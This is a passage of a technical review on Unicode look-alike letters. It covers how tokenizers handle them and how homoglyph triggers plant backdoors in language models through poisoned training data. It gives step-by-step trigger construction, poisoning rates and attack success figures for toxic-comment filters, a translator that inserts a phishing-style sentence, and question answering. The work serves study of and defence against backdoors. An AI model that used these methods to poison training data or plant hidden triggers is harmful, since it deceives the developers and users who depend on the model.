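There are too many pairs of characters to examine by hand, so several researchers have drawn the characters with a font and used a program to compare the images. Suzuki and colleagues used GNU Unifont, which covers a very wide range of characters but draws them as coarse patterns of pixels. Unifont contained 52,457 of the 123,006 characters that the rules for domain names permitted. They called the resulting list of look-alikes SimChar.

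SimChar had 13,208 pairs. The official file had 627 pairs in which both characters were allowed in domain names, and only 127 of these were also in SimChar. The limits of the font and the official file's inclusion of loose resemblances partly explain the small overlap. Suzuki and colleagues report that people find SimChar's pairs more confusing than the official ones. Only 316 of the look-alikes that SimChar added are for basic Latin characters, so most of the additions do not concern English.

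Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to judge how alike characters look. They suspected that most look-alikes were still unrecorded, partly because the official list contains few Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, so they did not train on known look-alikes. Each training example had two images of the same character, often in different fonts, and one image of another character picked at random, since two random characters almost never look alike. The network turned each image into a list of numbers, and training pulled the lists for the first two images together and pushed the third away. After training, characters with similar lists were candidate look-alikes.

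The network correctly judged whether two characters were look-alikes in 91 per cent of cases. An earlier method, which measured how well two images compress together, was right in 64 per cent. Sorting characters into groups was harder. Deng and colleagues took 1,313 groups from the official list and matched each with the most similar group that their method produced. They scored each match by dividing the number of characters shared by the two groups by the total number of distinct characters in them. If the official group has four members and the predicted one contains three of them plus one other character, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The average was 0.592, against 0.430 for a simple baseline.

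The network also produced 8,452 candidate look-alikes missing from the official file. Deng and colleagues inspected a random sample and judged only that some were probably real. Caution is warranted because the 116,294 characters they could draw form about 6.8 billion pairs, so wrongly matching even one pair in a million would produce some 6,800 false look-alikes.

A search for Latin look-alikes comes closer to what an attacker targeting English text would need. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the developer paultendo scanned 23,317 characters in 230 fonts and reported 793 look-alikes from 96 scripts. Nearly half are vertical strokes from obscure scripts, and a plain stroke resembles a lowercase l or a capital I in many fonts.

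Such a total depends on how similar two characters must look to be counted. In related measurements, paultendo averages the distance between the characters in each pair across about fifty fonts, with a lower number meaning a closer resemblance. Latin o and Greek ο are 0.035 apart, v and ν 0.301, and p and ρ 0.503. The Georgian letter ი, which paultendo describes as a genuine gap in the official file, is 0.39 from o. That is closer than ρ is to p, a pair the file does list.

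Missing entries are a problem mainly for defenders who rely on the file to find suspicious letters. Attackers gain less from them, because the file already contains the Cyrillic а, е and о, which are harder to notice than most letters from obscure scripts.

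## What a language model receives in place of a look-alike letter

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, each of which has a numeric ID. The model receives these IDs instead of letters and uses each one to look up a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted to suit how the token is used. The third premise of the argument, that a look-alike letter gives different tokens from the ordinary letter, therefore means that "have" and "hаvе" (with Cyrillic а and е) must produce different IDs.

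### One word through three kinds of tokenizer

The simplest tokenizer is a dictionary that gives each whole word an ID. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes how early language models replaced any word outside the dictionary with [UNK], a token for unknown words. No English dictionary contains "hаvе" with two Cyrillic letters, so it becomes [UNK], as do rare surnames and most misspellings. The model receives the same token in each case, with no information about which word it replaced.

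Later tokenizers mostly avoid this by keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces that are in the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives the example of "annoyingly", which may become "annoying" and "ly".

WordPiece, the tokenization method used in Google's 2018 model BERT, marks a piece that continues a word with "##". It takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. "have" is common enough to be a single piece. The tokenizer has to split "hаvе", written with Cyrillic а and е, into h, ##а, ##v and ##е, which it can do only if the vocabulary contains both Cyrillic pieces. If either is missing, the tokenizer discards the pieces it has already matched and replaces the whole word with one [UNK].

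Software does not always follow this rule. Before version 3.0.0, the language-processing library Apache OpenNLP kept the pieces before the missing one and put the unknown token after them, according to its documentation page *Class WordpieceTokenizer*. With ##а missing, the altered word would have become h and [UNK] in those earlier versions, but only [UNK] from 3.0.0 on. A backdoor trained on one form might not be triggered by the other.

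Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by starting with the smallest units and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If the smallest units are characters, some characters may still be missing from the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* notes that BPE then marks only the missing character as unknown, not the whole word.

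GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, starts from bytes instead of characters. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store all text as bytes. GPT-2's vocabulary contains all 256 of them, so it can represent any character and has no need of [UNK]. A Latin a is the single byte 61 (in hexadecimal). Cyrillic а takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text:

1. The code point U+0430 is 1072 in decimal and 10000110000 in binary, which is eleven binary digits.
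2. UTF-8 stores a number of this size in two bytes with the pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, where the eleven x's are free places.
3. Filling the places in order gives 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal.

Cyrillic е (U+0435) becomes D0 B5 in the same way. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) lists the IDs that GPT-2's tokenizer then produces. The paper proposes look-alike letters as a hidden mark that would reveal whether a model had trained on a document. GPT-2 attaches each space to the word that follows, so the pieces in the last column include those spaces.

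| Text | GPT-2's token IDs | What the tokens contain |
|---|---|---|
| have | 423 | The whole word with its space |
| hаve, with Cyrillic а | 289, 16142, 303 | Space and h; а; ve |
| hаvе, with Cyrillic а and е | 289, 16142, 85, 16843 | Space and h; а; v; е |
| а, the Cyrillic letter as a word by itself | 12466, 108 | Space and D0; B0 |

Token 16142 represents the bytes D0 B0, which encode the Cyrillic letter а. When Wei and colleagues replace the Latin a in "dream" with this letter, the word's token IDs change from 4320 to 288, 260, 16142, 76.

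In the last row, the same letter is split between two tokens. GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order BPE created them, and it applies earlier merges first. Merging a space with D0 gives token 12466, while merging D0 with B0 gives token 16142. When a space precedes the letter, D0 therefore merges with the space first, leaving B0 as token 108. Inside a word, no space precedes the letter, so its two bytes merge into 16142. A trigger letter may therefore reach the model as different tokens depending on whether it starts a word or falls in the middle of one. An attacker can avoid this variation by always altering the same word in the same place.

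The third premise always holds for a tokenizer of this kind, provided nothing changes the text before tokenization. Each token sequence converts back into exactly one byte sequence, so two strings with different bytes cannot have the same token sequence.

### Which letters BERT can represent

With WordPiece, the result depends on the letter, which anyone can look up in BERT's public vocabulary. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019) counts the pieces in the multilingual version by script. Of roughly 119,500 pieces, 13,782 contain Cyrillic letters, 1,566 Greek, 1,236 Armenian, 705 Georgian and 4 Mongolian. In multilingual BERT, a Russian letter in an English word is therefore likely to produce a run of rare pieces, while a look-alike from a script with little or no coverage is more likely to produce [UNK].

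English BERT has a separate and much smaller vocabulary, so the multilingual counts do not show which Cyrillic letters it contains. The vocabulary must also contain the letter in the right form, which is а at the beginning of a word and ##а in any later position. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which describes attacks on automatic fact-checkers, states that homoglyphs in the input of a BERT classifier can become either [UNK] or incorrect pieces of words. Li and colleagues observed [UNK] in the models they attacked, but other look-alikes may not produce it.

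A tokenizer can lose a correctly spelled word if its vocabulary lacks just one of the word's characters. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *TokSuite* that multilingual BERT's tokenizer turned the Turkish word "ineğin" ("of the cow") into [UNK]. It split the misspelling "inekin", in which k replaces ğ, into two ordinary pieces.

A run of rare pieces gives an attacker a more specific trigger than [UNK] does, because it identifies the substituted letter and leaves the neighbouring letters legible. [UNK] replaces the whole word, so "hаvе" and "pаypal" would become the same token, and the model cannot tell which look-alike caused it or whether there was one. Altıntaş and colleagues report that multilingual BERT also uses an unknown token for the Japanese flag emoji.

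Some look-alikes are removed before WordPiece processes the text. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize* describes how text is prepared for the "uncased" versions of BERT, which ignore capitals. The software makes every letter lower-case, splits accented letters into letter and accent, and deletes the accent. The dotted ạ of airfrạnce.com would become a plain a, with the same token as any other a, so it could not serve as a trigger. Cyrillic а has no accent, so it passes through unchanged. A Cyrillic capital В becomes a small в, which no longer resembles a Latin b, but the model still receives a different ID than it would for the Latin letter.

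### What look-alikes do to models that nobody has tampered with

The unfamiliar tokens can also cause errors in a model without a backdoor, which is called evasion. The rate of these errors is the baseline for any backdoor result.

Boucher and colleagues showed in 2021 that the errors could be severe. When they entered "paypal" into Google Translate's English-to-Russian service, it returned "PayPal". When they replaced one Latin a with a Cyrillic а, it returned "папа", the Russian for "father".

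They then tested eight models on five tasks, including translation and the detection of abusive comments. Besides homoglyphs, they tried invisible characters, control characters that reverse the order of letters, and characters that a backspace deletes from the screen. They took their homoglyphs from Unicode's list of characters that are meant to look the same, so the altered sentences were hard to spot. Each sentence could have up to five changes. A search program chose the changes by trying a set of 32 candidates, recording how the model's output changed, and combining the most damaging candidates over up to ten rounds. The program didn't need access to the model's internals.

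Homoglyphs, reordering and deletion lowered the performance of an IBM abusive-comment classifier by up to 75 per cent. Boucher and colleagues also tried to force particular answers from a model that classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. A third of these attempts would succeed without any changes, because one of the three target answers is the correct one. With five changes, up to 80 per cent succeeded, but this figure is for the most effective of the four techniques, which may not have been homoglyphs.

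An attack success rate of 80 per cent is thus possible without a backdoor. But the search program tailored its changes to each sentence and could query the model hundreds of times, whereas a backdoor trigger is normally the same in every input and works at the first attempt. These results show how a clean model can fail in the worst case, and they greatly overstate how often one fixed substitution would make it give one particular answer.

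*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) comes closer to measuring an ordinary substitution. It tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, by replacing a growing share of the characters in each text with look-alikes. The detector had recognised every text before the change.

| Share of characters swapped | Average number of swaps per text | Texts that escaped detection | Average detector score |
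|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Beyond 20 per cent, further swaps made almost no difference, and the detector still caught 59 per cent of the texts with nearly 90 swaps in each. The paper attributes the evasions to rare tokens or [UNK], which the detector was not trained to handle. Only rare tokens can be the cause here, because RoBERTa has a byte-level tokenizer like GPT-2's, which does not turn unfamiliar characters into [UNK].

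The figures help in judging whether altered letters are acting as a trigger. Two or three altered letters in one of these texts would be about 1 per cent of its characters, well under the lowest rate in the experiment. Even that lowest rate changed only 13 per cent of the verdicts. If a suspect copy of the detector gave the attacker's answer on nearly every text with two or three altered letters, the disturbance alone would be unlikely to explain this. That explanation would be more likely if the attacker had chosen the letters through a search like Boucher and colleagues'.

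### Where newer models cope and where they fail

Tokenizers are hard to compare using released models, which also differ in size and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that differed only in the tokenizer. They took the tokenizers from well-known models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Each model completed simple statements such as "The capital of France is" by choosing one of four answers, first with the text in ordinary letters and then with the text altered in various ways.

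They report the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy on ordinary text} - \text{accuracy on altered text}}{\text{accuracy on ordinary text}}$$

English homoglyphs caused an average loss of 0.11, which would lower a model's accuracy from 95 per cent on the ordinary questions to about 85 per cent. English spelling mistakes caused a slightly larger loss of 0.14. Styled letters, such as letters inside circles, caused a far larger loss. Unicode also encodes these as separate characters, but a reader can usually see that they are unusual.

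| Tokenizer taken from | Loss from homoglyphs | Loss from styled letters |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| XGLM | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| ByT5, which makes every byte a token | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Aya | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Average of all fourteen | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The small differences in the middle column mean little because the English part of the test has 1,180 items across 42 kinds of alteration. With about 28 items for each kind, a single answer can shift the loss by 0.03 or more. Aya's 0.28 is too large to dismiss this way, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause.

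The low average is more striking because the training text was in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. None of these languages uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so Cyrillic letters can have appeared in the training text only in stray text such as quotations. The models presumably answered from the unaltered parts of the question. A commercial model trained on a lot of Russian has much better vectors for these letters.

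XGLM does well on styled letters because its tokenizer first rewrites the text with NFKC. A circled a becomes a plain a and produces the same tokens, so the third premise fails for such characters in XGLM. NFKC does not change Cyrillic а, so it cannot explain XGLM's low loss from Cyrillic homoglyphs, and those letters can still serve as triggers.

Altıntaş and colleagues also tested models that companies and research groups had already released. For these models, they report homoglyphs only within a wider category of English "noise", which also includes typing errors, scanning errors and misplaced spaces. The average loss from noise was 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the fourteen specially trained models. In the Qwen3 family, the loss fell from 0.12 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 0.01 at 4 billion, and stayed between −0.03 and 0.04 in the larger models. (A negative loss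 means the model did slightly better on the altered text.) Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters lost 0.01, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion lost 0.07.

They conclude that the choice of tokenizer affects robustness more than model size, except for noise. When they trained the Llama 3.2 version at three sizes, the loss from English noise fell from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.15 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 7 billion. Styled letters remained difficult at every size. Among the released models, the loss from styled letters averaged 0.46 and ranged from 0.30 for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters to 0.63 for a small Llama 3.2 model, apart from an old XGLM model that again benefited from NFKC.

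A model that answers correctly despite a Cyrillic letter has still received different tokens. It has learned to give the same answer for both forms of the word, and an attacker's training examples can teach it an exception. A clean model seldom reacts to the substitution. This helps the attacker somewhat, because there are few odd answers that might draw attention to the letters, and it gives the experimenter a clearer comparison.

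*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to write problems that students can read but chatbots misread. The paper reports that most popular chatbots recognise many, but not all, homoglyphs and recover the original characters.

The experimenters showed a chatbot each candidate character by itself and kept the ones it could not identify. Most of the popular chatbots, including Google's Gemini, failed to identify one form of the digit 7 that people read easily. A chatbot might still guess such a character from the rest of a problem, so this test probably overestimates the difficulty. But if an attacker used that 7 as a trigger, a wrong answer might come from misreading the digit rather than from the backdoor.

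## The homograph-replacement backdoor in classification, translation and question answering

Li and colleagues trained models to make one chosen mistake on text with look-alike letters, instead of the scattered mistakes an unmodified model makes. They did this for filtering abusive comments, translating English into French, and answering questions about a passage. They used BERT and a translation model of similar age, so current models may behave differently.

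Triggers made by changing single characters appeared about a year before the homograph attack. In *BadNL* (2020, later revised), Chen, Salem and colleagues either misspelt one word in each text ("ideas" became "ideal") or hid an invisible character inside it. With invisible characters, their attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews was 99.9 per cent. *Natural Backdoor Attack on Text Data* (2020) required that neither a grammar checker nor a human reader should discover the trigger. Li and colleagues, who released the first version of their paper on 1 May 2021, tried to meet that requirement with look-alike letters, which appear to leave the spelling unchanged.

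### How the attack works

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically plant altered text where a developer's crawler collects it, and they cite research on false information in Wikipedia, a common source of training text. The developer then fine-tunes a model that has already learned general language, training it further for a particular task.

This scenario suits translation best. An attacker can put an English sentence and its French version side by side on a website, and so control both the input and the output that the model learns. For toxic comment classification, crawled comments usually come without labels. Someone has to mark each one as toxic or harmless, and the attack works only if the altered comments receive the wrong label, so the attacker must supply a labelled dataset or influence the labellers.

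The altered examples are easy to make:

1. Li and colleagues took version 13 of Unicode's list of confusable characters and turned it into a dictionary that gives all the look-alikes of each letter.
2. They chose a position in the text (front, middle or rear) and a number of characters, from one to five.
3. They replaced the characters there with look-alikes from the dictionary.
4. They gave each altered text the attacker's output, mixed these examples with the clean ones, and fine-tuned the model in the usual way.

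Li and colleagues show how BERT's tokenizer handles such text. Their pattern, applied to the sentence "The museum opens at nine.", gives the following tokens:

| Position of the trigger | Letters replaced | Tokens that BERT receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | the, museum, opens, at, nine, full stop |
| Front | T, h, e | [UNK], museum, opens, at, nine, full stop |
| Middle | o, p, e in "opens" | the, museum, [UNK], at, nine, full stop |
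| Rear | i, n, e in "nine" | the, museum, opens, at, [UNK], full stop |

They explain that the attack works because [UNK] is rare in ordinary English text, so it stands out and training ties it to the attacker's output. They contrast this with TextBugger, an earlier evasion tool, which has to find and damage the words that most affect the model's prediction. It might split "awful" into "awf ul", which BERT's tokenizer cuts into three ordinary pieces. A backdoor trigger can sit in any word, however unimportant, because the model learns the trigger's effect during training.

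### Toxic comments

For the first experiment, Li and colleagues started with 159,571 labelled comments from a public competition. They selected the 16,225 that belonged to at least one of six toxic categories and an equal number of harmless ones, then set aside a tenth for testing, which left about 29,200 for training. The attacker wanted to get toxic comments past the filter, so the altered examples were toxic comments labelled harmless.

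The measure of clean performance was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and BERT fine-tuned on clean data reached 94.80 per cent.

With a poisoning rate of 3 per cent, or about 876 comments, the ASR depended on the length and position of the trigger:

| Characters replaced | ASR, front | ASR, middle | ASR, rear |
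|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

The AUC of these fifteen classifiers stayed between 94.21 and 95.32 per cent, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. With three characters replaced at the front, only 87 altered comments (0.3 per cent) gave an ASR of 97.91 per cent, and ten times as many raised it by less than one point.

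Longer triggers probably work better because BERT's vocabulary contains some of the look-alikes, so a single replacement doesn't always produce [UNK]. If it did, further replacements in the same word would make no difference, since one unrepresentable letter is enough to turn the whole word into [UNK]. If a single replacement at the front produces [UNK] 83.70 per cent of the time, and the backdoor works exactly when [UNK] appears, two independent replacements would succeed with probability 1 − 0.163², or 97.3 per cent, not far from the measured 94.95. The same calculation for the middle gives 90.2 per cent, against a measured 94.40. A longer trigger may also run into a second word and produce two unknown tokens.

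### Translation

The translation experiment used WMT 2014, a standard collection of about 40.8 million English sentences and their French translations. Li and colleagues started from a publicly available model already trained on this collection and fine-tuned it for one more pass through the data. In each altered pair, they replaced the first three letters or digits of the English sentence with look-alikes. They also added a French sentence before the translation, telling readers that more information about the election was available "on our website".

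One test sentence begins "Unfortunately, aid budgets are threatened by fiscal weakness". With the trigger in "Unfortunately", the backdoored model produced the sentence about the election and then a correct translation of the rest. A user who checked part of the translation would find it accurate, which might make the added sentence more credible. An attacker could use such a sentence to send people to a phishing site.

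The attack success rate on 1,000 altered test sentences was close to 100 per cent even at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.05 per cent. On clean sentences, the backdoored models' BLEU scores were on average 0.32 higher than the 44.03 scored by a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data.

The rate is low, but 0.05 per cent of this collection is 20,421 sentence pairs. Producing them took 37 seconds on an ordinary processor. Planting that many where a developer collects translations would take much more work, and the experiment doesn't test whether anyone could do it unnoticed.

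Li and colleagues also moved the trigger. They took a model trained with the trigger at the front of the sentence and tested it with the trigger elsewhere:

| Position of the trigger in the test | ASR, length 1 | ASR, length 2 | ASR, length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Random | 9.1% | 20.1% | 35.6% |
| End | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.7% |

The paper defines this length as a number of characters but describes it as a number of words when introducing the position test, so the unit is uncertain. The translator had learned to react to unusual characters at the beginning of a sentence, and the same kind of change almost never worked at the end. Some successes at random positions may come from triggers that happened to land near the beginning.

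### Question answering

For question answering, Li and colleagues used SQuAD 1.1, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The model can only answer with text copied from the passage, so the attacker has to alter the passage as well as the question. The researchers inserted the sentence "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" into the passage, replaced a few letters in the question with look-alikes, and trained BERT to answer from the inserted sentence.

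In one example, the passage is about the University of Notre Dame and the question asks what percentage of its students study abroad. The correct answer is 57.6%, but with the trigger at the end of the question, the backdoored model answered "apple".

Altering 27 of the 92,024 training questions, about 0.03 per cent, gave an ASR of 91.12 per cent. Three backdoored models matched the reference answer exactly on 80.92, 80.72 and 79.87 per cent of clean questions. These scores are all higher than the clean model's, which Li and colleagues give as 79.74 per cent in one place and 78.74 in another.

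A model trained with look-alikes in one part of the question still gave the attacker's answer when the look-alikes appeared in another part. The shortness of questions may partly explain the difference from translation. The task may matter too, because the model only has to choose between the real answer and the inserted sentence.

Li and colleagues count the attack as successful only if the answer exactly matches the one the attacker chose. They describe that answer as the whole sentence about apples, but their printed example shows only "apple", so it is unclear which answer they counted. The threat is also limited because the attacker must alter the passage. Someone who can edit the text that a question-answering system relies on could often insert a false fact directly, without a backdoor. The backdoor does let the attacker control when the false answer appears, since users who ask in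 ordinary letters still get the right one.

### Less training data than a fluent sentence needs

Li and colleagues admit that a spell-checker could easily flag the altered words. They therefore tested a second kind of trigger, a fluent sentence generated by a language model such as GPT-2, whose style the victim model learns to recognise. The models generally needed more poisoned data to learn it:

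| Task | Look-alike letters | Sentences generated with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 97.91% ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.3% | 97% at 3% |
| Translation | Nearly 100% at 0.05% | Over 95% at 0.5% |
| Question answering | 91.12% at 0.03% | About 92% at 0.5% |

The comparison is rough because they did not test both triggers at all the same rates. For question answering, the lowest rate they tried with GPT-2 was 0.5 per cent, so fewer examples might have been enough. But the results fit their explanation that a style of writing is a subtle pattern spread over many words, while [UNK] is one token that seldom occurs otherwise.

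In another experiment, they appended ordinary sentences to 292 comments as triggers. The ASR was only 38 per cent when they drew the sentences at random from a collection of more than 9,000, but 98 per cent when they drew from only 100. A trigger that changes too much from one example to the next is hard to learn. The look-alikes also varied, but the tokenizer turned many different characters into the same [UNK], so the model received a consistent signal.

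### Would a reader notice?

Li and colleagues present their triggers as inconspicuous to human inspectors, but they report no study in which people looked for them. They rely on the characters being in Unicode's list of confusables, which includes loose resemblances as well as perfect ones. For translation, they picked characters from the list at random.

The printed example replaces the first three letters of "Unfortunately" with a bold italic U, an n in Fraktur (an old German style of type) and a typewriter-style f, all from a set of characters meant for mathematics. A reader can still make out the result, 𝑼𝔫𝚏ortunately, but will probably notice that the first three letters look wrong. If the font lacks these characters, empty boxes may appear instead.

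An attacker could restrict the dictionary to near-perfect matches such as the Cyrillic а, е and о. This would make the trigger much harder to see, but it might also change the results. BERT's vocabulary is more likely to contain common Cyrillic letters than mathematical Fraktur, so the tokenizer might split the altered word into rare pieces instead of replacing it with [UNK]. A model could probably learn that pattern too, but the reported figures are for the mixed dictionary and do not measure how well the attack works with only letters that a reader cannot distinguish.

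For *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues asked users how similar in meaning the altered texts were to the originals, and found that their less obtrusive triggers preserved the meaning well. This is weaker than showing that people overlook a trigger, because a reader may understand "𝑼𝔫𝚏ortunately" perfectly and still notice that it looks odd.

### If [UNK] is the trigger, other unknown words work too

If the backdoor responds to the [UNK] token, the attacker cannot train the model to respond to look-alikes alone, because BERT produces the same token for any other word it cannot represent.

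Suppose a backdoored filter lets toxic comments through when the first word contains look-alikes that BERT cannot represent. It will also let through a toxic comment that begins with an unsupported emoji, if the rest of the text is the same. Anyone who types an unsupported character there can therefore activate the attacker's secret trigger by accident.

How much this matters depends on where the unknown word must appear. In translation, the position test suggests that a single unknown word would often set off the backdoor at the beginning of a sentence but hardly ever at the end. In question answering, an unknown word almost anywhere in the question might set it off, though the system would still need a passage that contains the attacker's answer. For toxic comments, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the three positions and do not report what happens when the trigger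 appears in a different position from the one used in training.

They also do not report a test with other unknown words, and clean performance is a poor substitute for one. If 1 per cent of the toxic comments in the test set contained a natural [UNK] and the backdoored classifier rated all of them harmless, its AUC would fall by less than one percentage point. The fifteen classifiers already differed from one another by more than that.

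Even when two triggers produce different tokens, a backdoor may respond to both. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained to respond to the phrase "Give your honest opinion." The ASR for that phrase was 100 per cent. When the experimenters replaced "honest" with a synonym that they had not used in training, the backdoor still worked:

| Word in place of "honest" | ASR |
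|---|---|
| truthful | 99.67% |
| sincere | 99.78% |
| candid | 95.61% |

Here the model had generalised from one word to others with a similar meaning. It could in principle have learned to tell them apart, since "honest" and "candid" have different tokens. A look-alike trigger made of rare tokens might also generalise to similar rare tokens, such as those for other Cyrillic letters. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show whether this happens, because the researchers varied the look-alikes during training and so taught the models to respond to a whole family of characters.

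### What a clean model would have done

Some of the altered toxic comments might also have got past a classifier without a backdoor, either because the look-alikes hid the only insulting word or because it would have misclassified the comment anyway. The ASR includes these cases.

Let $b$ be the share of the same altered comments that a classifier trained only on clean data would let through, and let $A$ be the backdoored classifier's ASR. If the backdoored classifier also misses every comment that the clean one misses, the backdoor's own effect is

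$$\frac{A - b}{1 - b}$$

This is the share of the comments caught by the clean classifier that the backdoored one lets through. Li and colleagues do not report $b$, but their main result is fairly robust to its value. With 87 altered comments, $A$ is 97.91 per cent. The backdoor's own effect would be 97.7 per cent if the clean classifier missed 10 per cent of the comments, and 96.5 per cent if it missed 40 per cent.

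The weakest result, an $A$ of 68.64 per cent for one character in the middle, depends more on $b$. The effect would be 65.2 per cent if $b$ were 10 per cent, and 47.7 per cent if $b$ were 40 per cent. A $b$ of 40 per cent is probably too high for a single altered letter. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* tested the detection of machine-written text and found that about 14 swaps per text let only 13 per cent escape.

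Li and colleagues also plotted the classifier's internal representations of the comments. Toxic comments with the trigger had moved away from other toxic comments and towards the harmless ones, which confirms that the backdoored classifier treats them as harmless. The plot does not show how far they would have moved in a clean classifier.

The other two tasks need this control much less, because a clean model is far less likely to give the attacker's answer by mistake than a filter with only two possible labels. A clean translator has practically no chance of adding a particular French sentence about an election, however the first three letters are changed. A clean question-answering model might occasionally select the sentence about apples when it cannot interpret the question, but it is unlikely to do so nine times in ten. A high ASR on these tasks is therefore strong evidence that the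 model learned the behaviour in training.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for words that act like triggers in models that nobody had poisoned. They downloaded 14 text classifiers and used search programs to find up to ten words that would push many different texts towards one chosen verdict. They succeeded with all 14, with an ASR above 80 per cent each time. For one classifier of film reviews, inserting the single word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90 per cent of the test reviews.

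These words came from a search designed to find each model's weaknesses, whereas Li and colleagues fixed their trigger before training. It would be a coincidence if [UNK] were such a weakness in a clean version of their filter. Still, the result means that an ASR of 80 or 90 per cent in a classifier doesn't by itself prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Tao and colleagues agree that the homograph attack essentially works by making a word unknown, but the natural triggers they describe for text are ordinary words.

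The missing comparison is not hard to make. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* includes it for a phrase trigger, with results for the original model, a model fine-tuned with 20 poisoned examples, and a model fine-tuned without them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the comment filter in less than an hour and a half on one graphics card, and they released their data and code, so others could add the same control to the look-alike experiment.

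### Later attacks on classifiers and translators

*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists the homograph attack among character-level attacks, along with one that inserts control characters. Several later attacks on machine translation systems have the same goal as Li and colleagues' attack but use triggers that anyone can read.

*Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) describes attacks on translation and summarisation. In one example, the name "Brunson" in an English sentence makes the model put a word chosen by the attacker into an otherwise normal German translation. The experimenters tested this on real tweets that mentioned the name, so they didn't have to alter the test sentences. Another version uses part of a word as the trigger, so invented names such as "cyson" and "sison" also work.

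A name has advantages over a look-alike letter as a trigger. It survives any text cleaning that leaves the words alone, and readers have no reason to find it suspicious. People who know nothing of the attack also use the name in their own writing, which can activate the backdoor. Accidental activation is a risk to an attacker who uses look-alike letters, but it is useful to one who wants to distort translations about a particular person.

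*Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) hides the poisoned data instead of the trigger. It targets translation models that learn many language pairs at once. The attacker adds altered examples to the Malay–Javanese data, which causes the model to mistranslate the trigger word from Indonesian into English. An inspection of the Indonesian–English data would find nothing wrong, because the attacker has not changed it.

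*Steganographic Backdoor Attacks in NLP* (2025) argues that research on inconspicuous triggers has diverted attention from a more realistic danger, backdoors that respond to the names of real people or organisations. Its method uses an optimisation program to rewrite examples that contain such a name. The rewritten examples read fluently and no longer resemble the trigger, but still teach the model to respond to it. The paper reports an ASR above 99 per cent at about a tenth of the poisoning rate that earlier methods needed. A reviewer who checked the code points in that training data would find no foreign letters.

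Look-alike letters remained in use as triggers elsewhere, notably in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), which applied them to models that turn text into images.

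## Look-alike triggers in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In Stable Diffusion, an openly available model from 2022, a text encoder first turns the prompt's tokens into vectors, together called an embedding. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the embedding to guide each step towards a picture that fits the prompt. The diffusion model receives the prompt only as an embedding, so whoever controls the encoder largely controls what the system draws.

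People also readily download text encoders from others. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. DALL-E 2 and many image search systems use the same encoder. *Rickrolling the Artist* points out that such applications usually use the encoder unchanged, so a backdoor in it does not have to survive further training.

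### What one foreign letter does to an untampered model

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* that look-alike letters affect these systems even without a backdoor. They gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" and got cities in various styles. When they replaced the first letter with a Greek capital alpha (U+0391), the cities had traditional Greek architecture, and two of them looked like Athens. In "A photo of an actress", replacing the o of "of" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike produced images of women whose features, clothes and jewellery matched stereotypes of those cultures.

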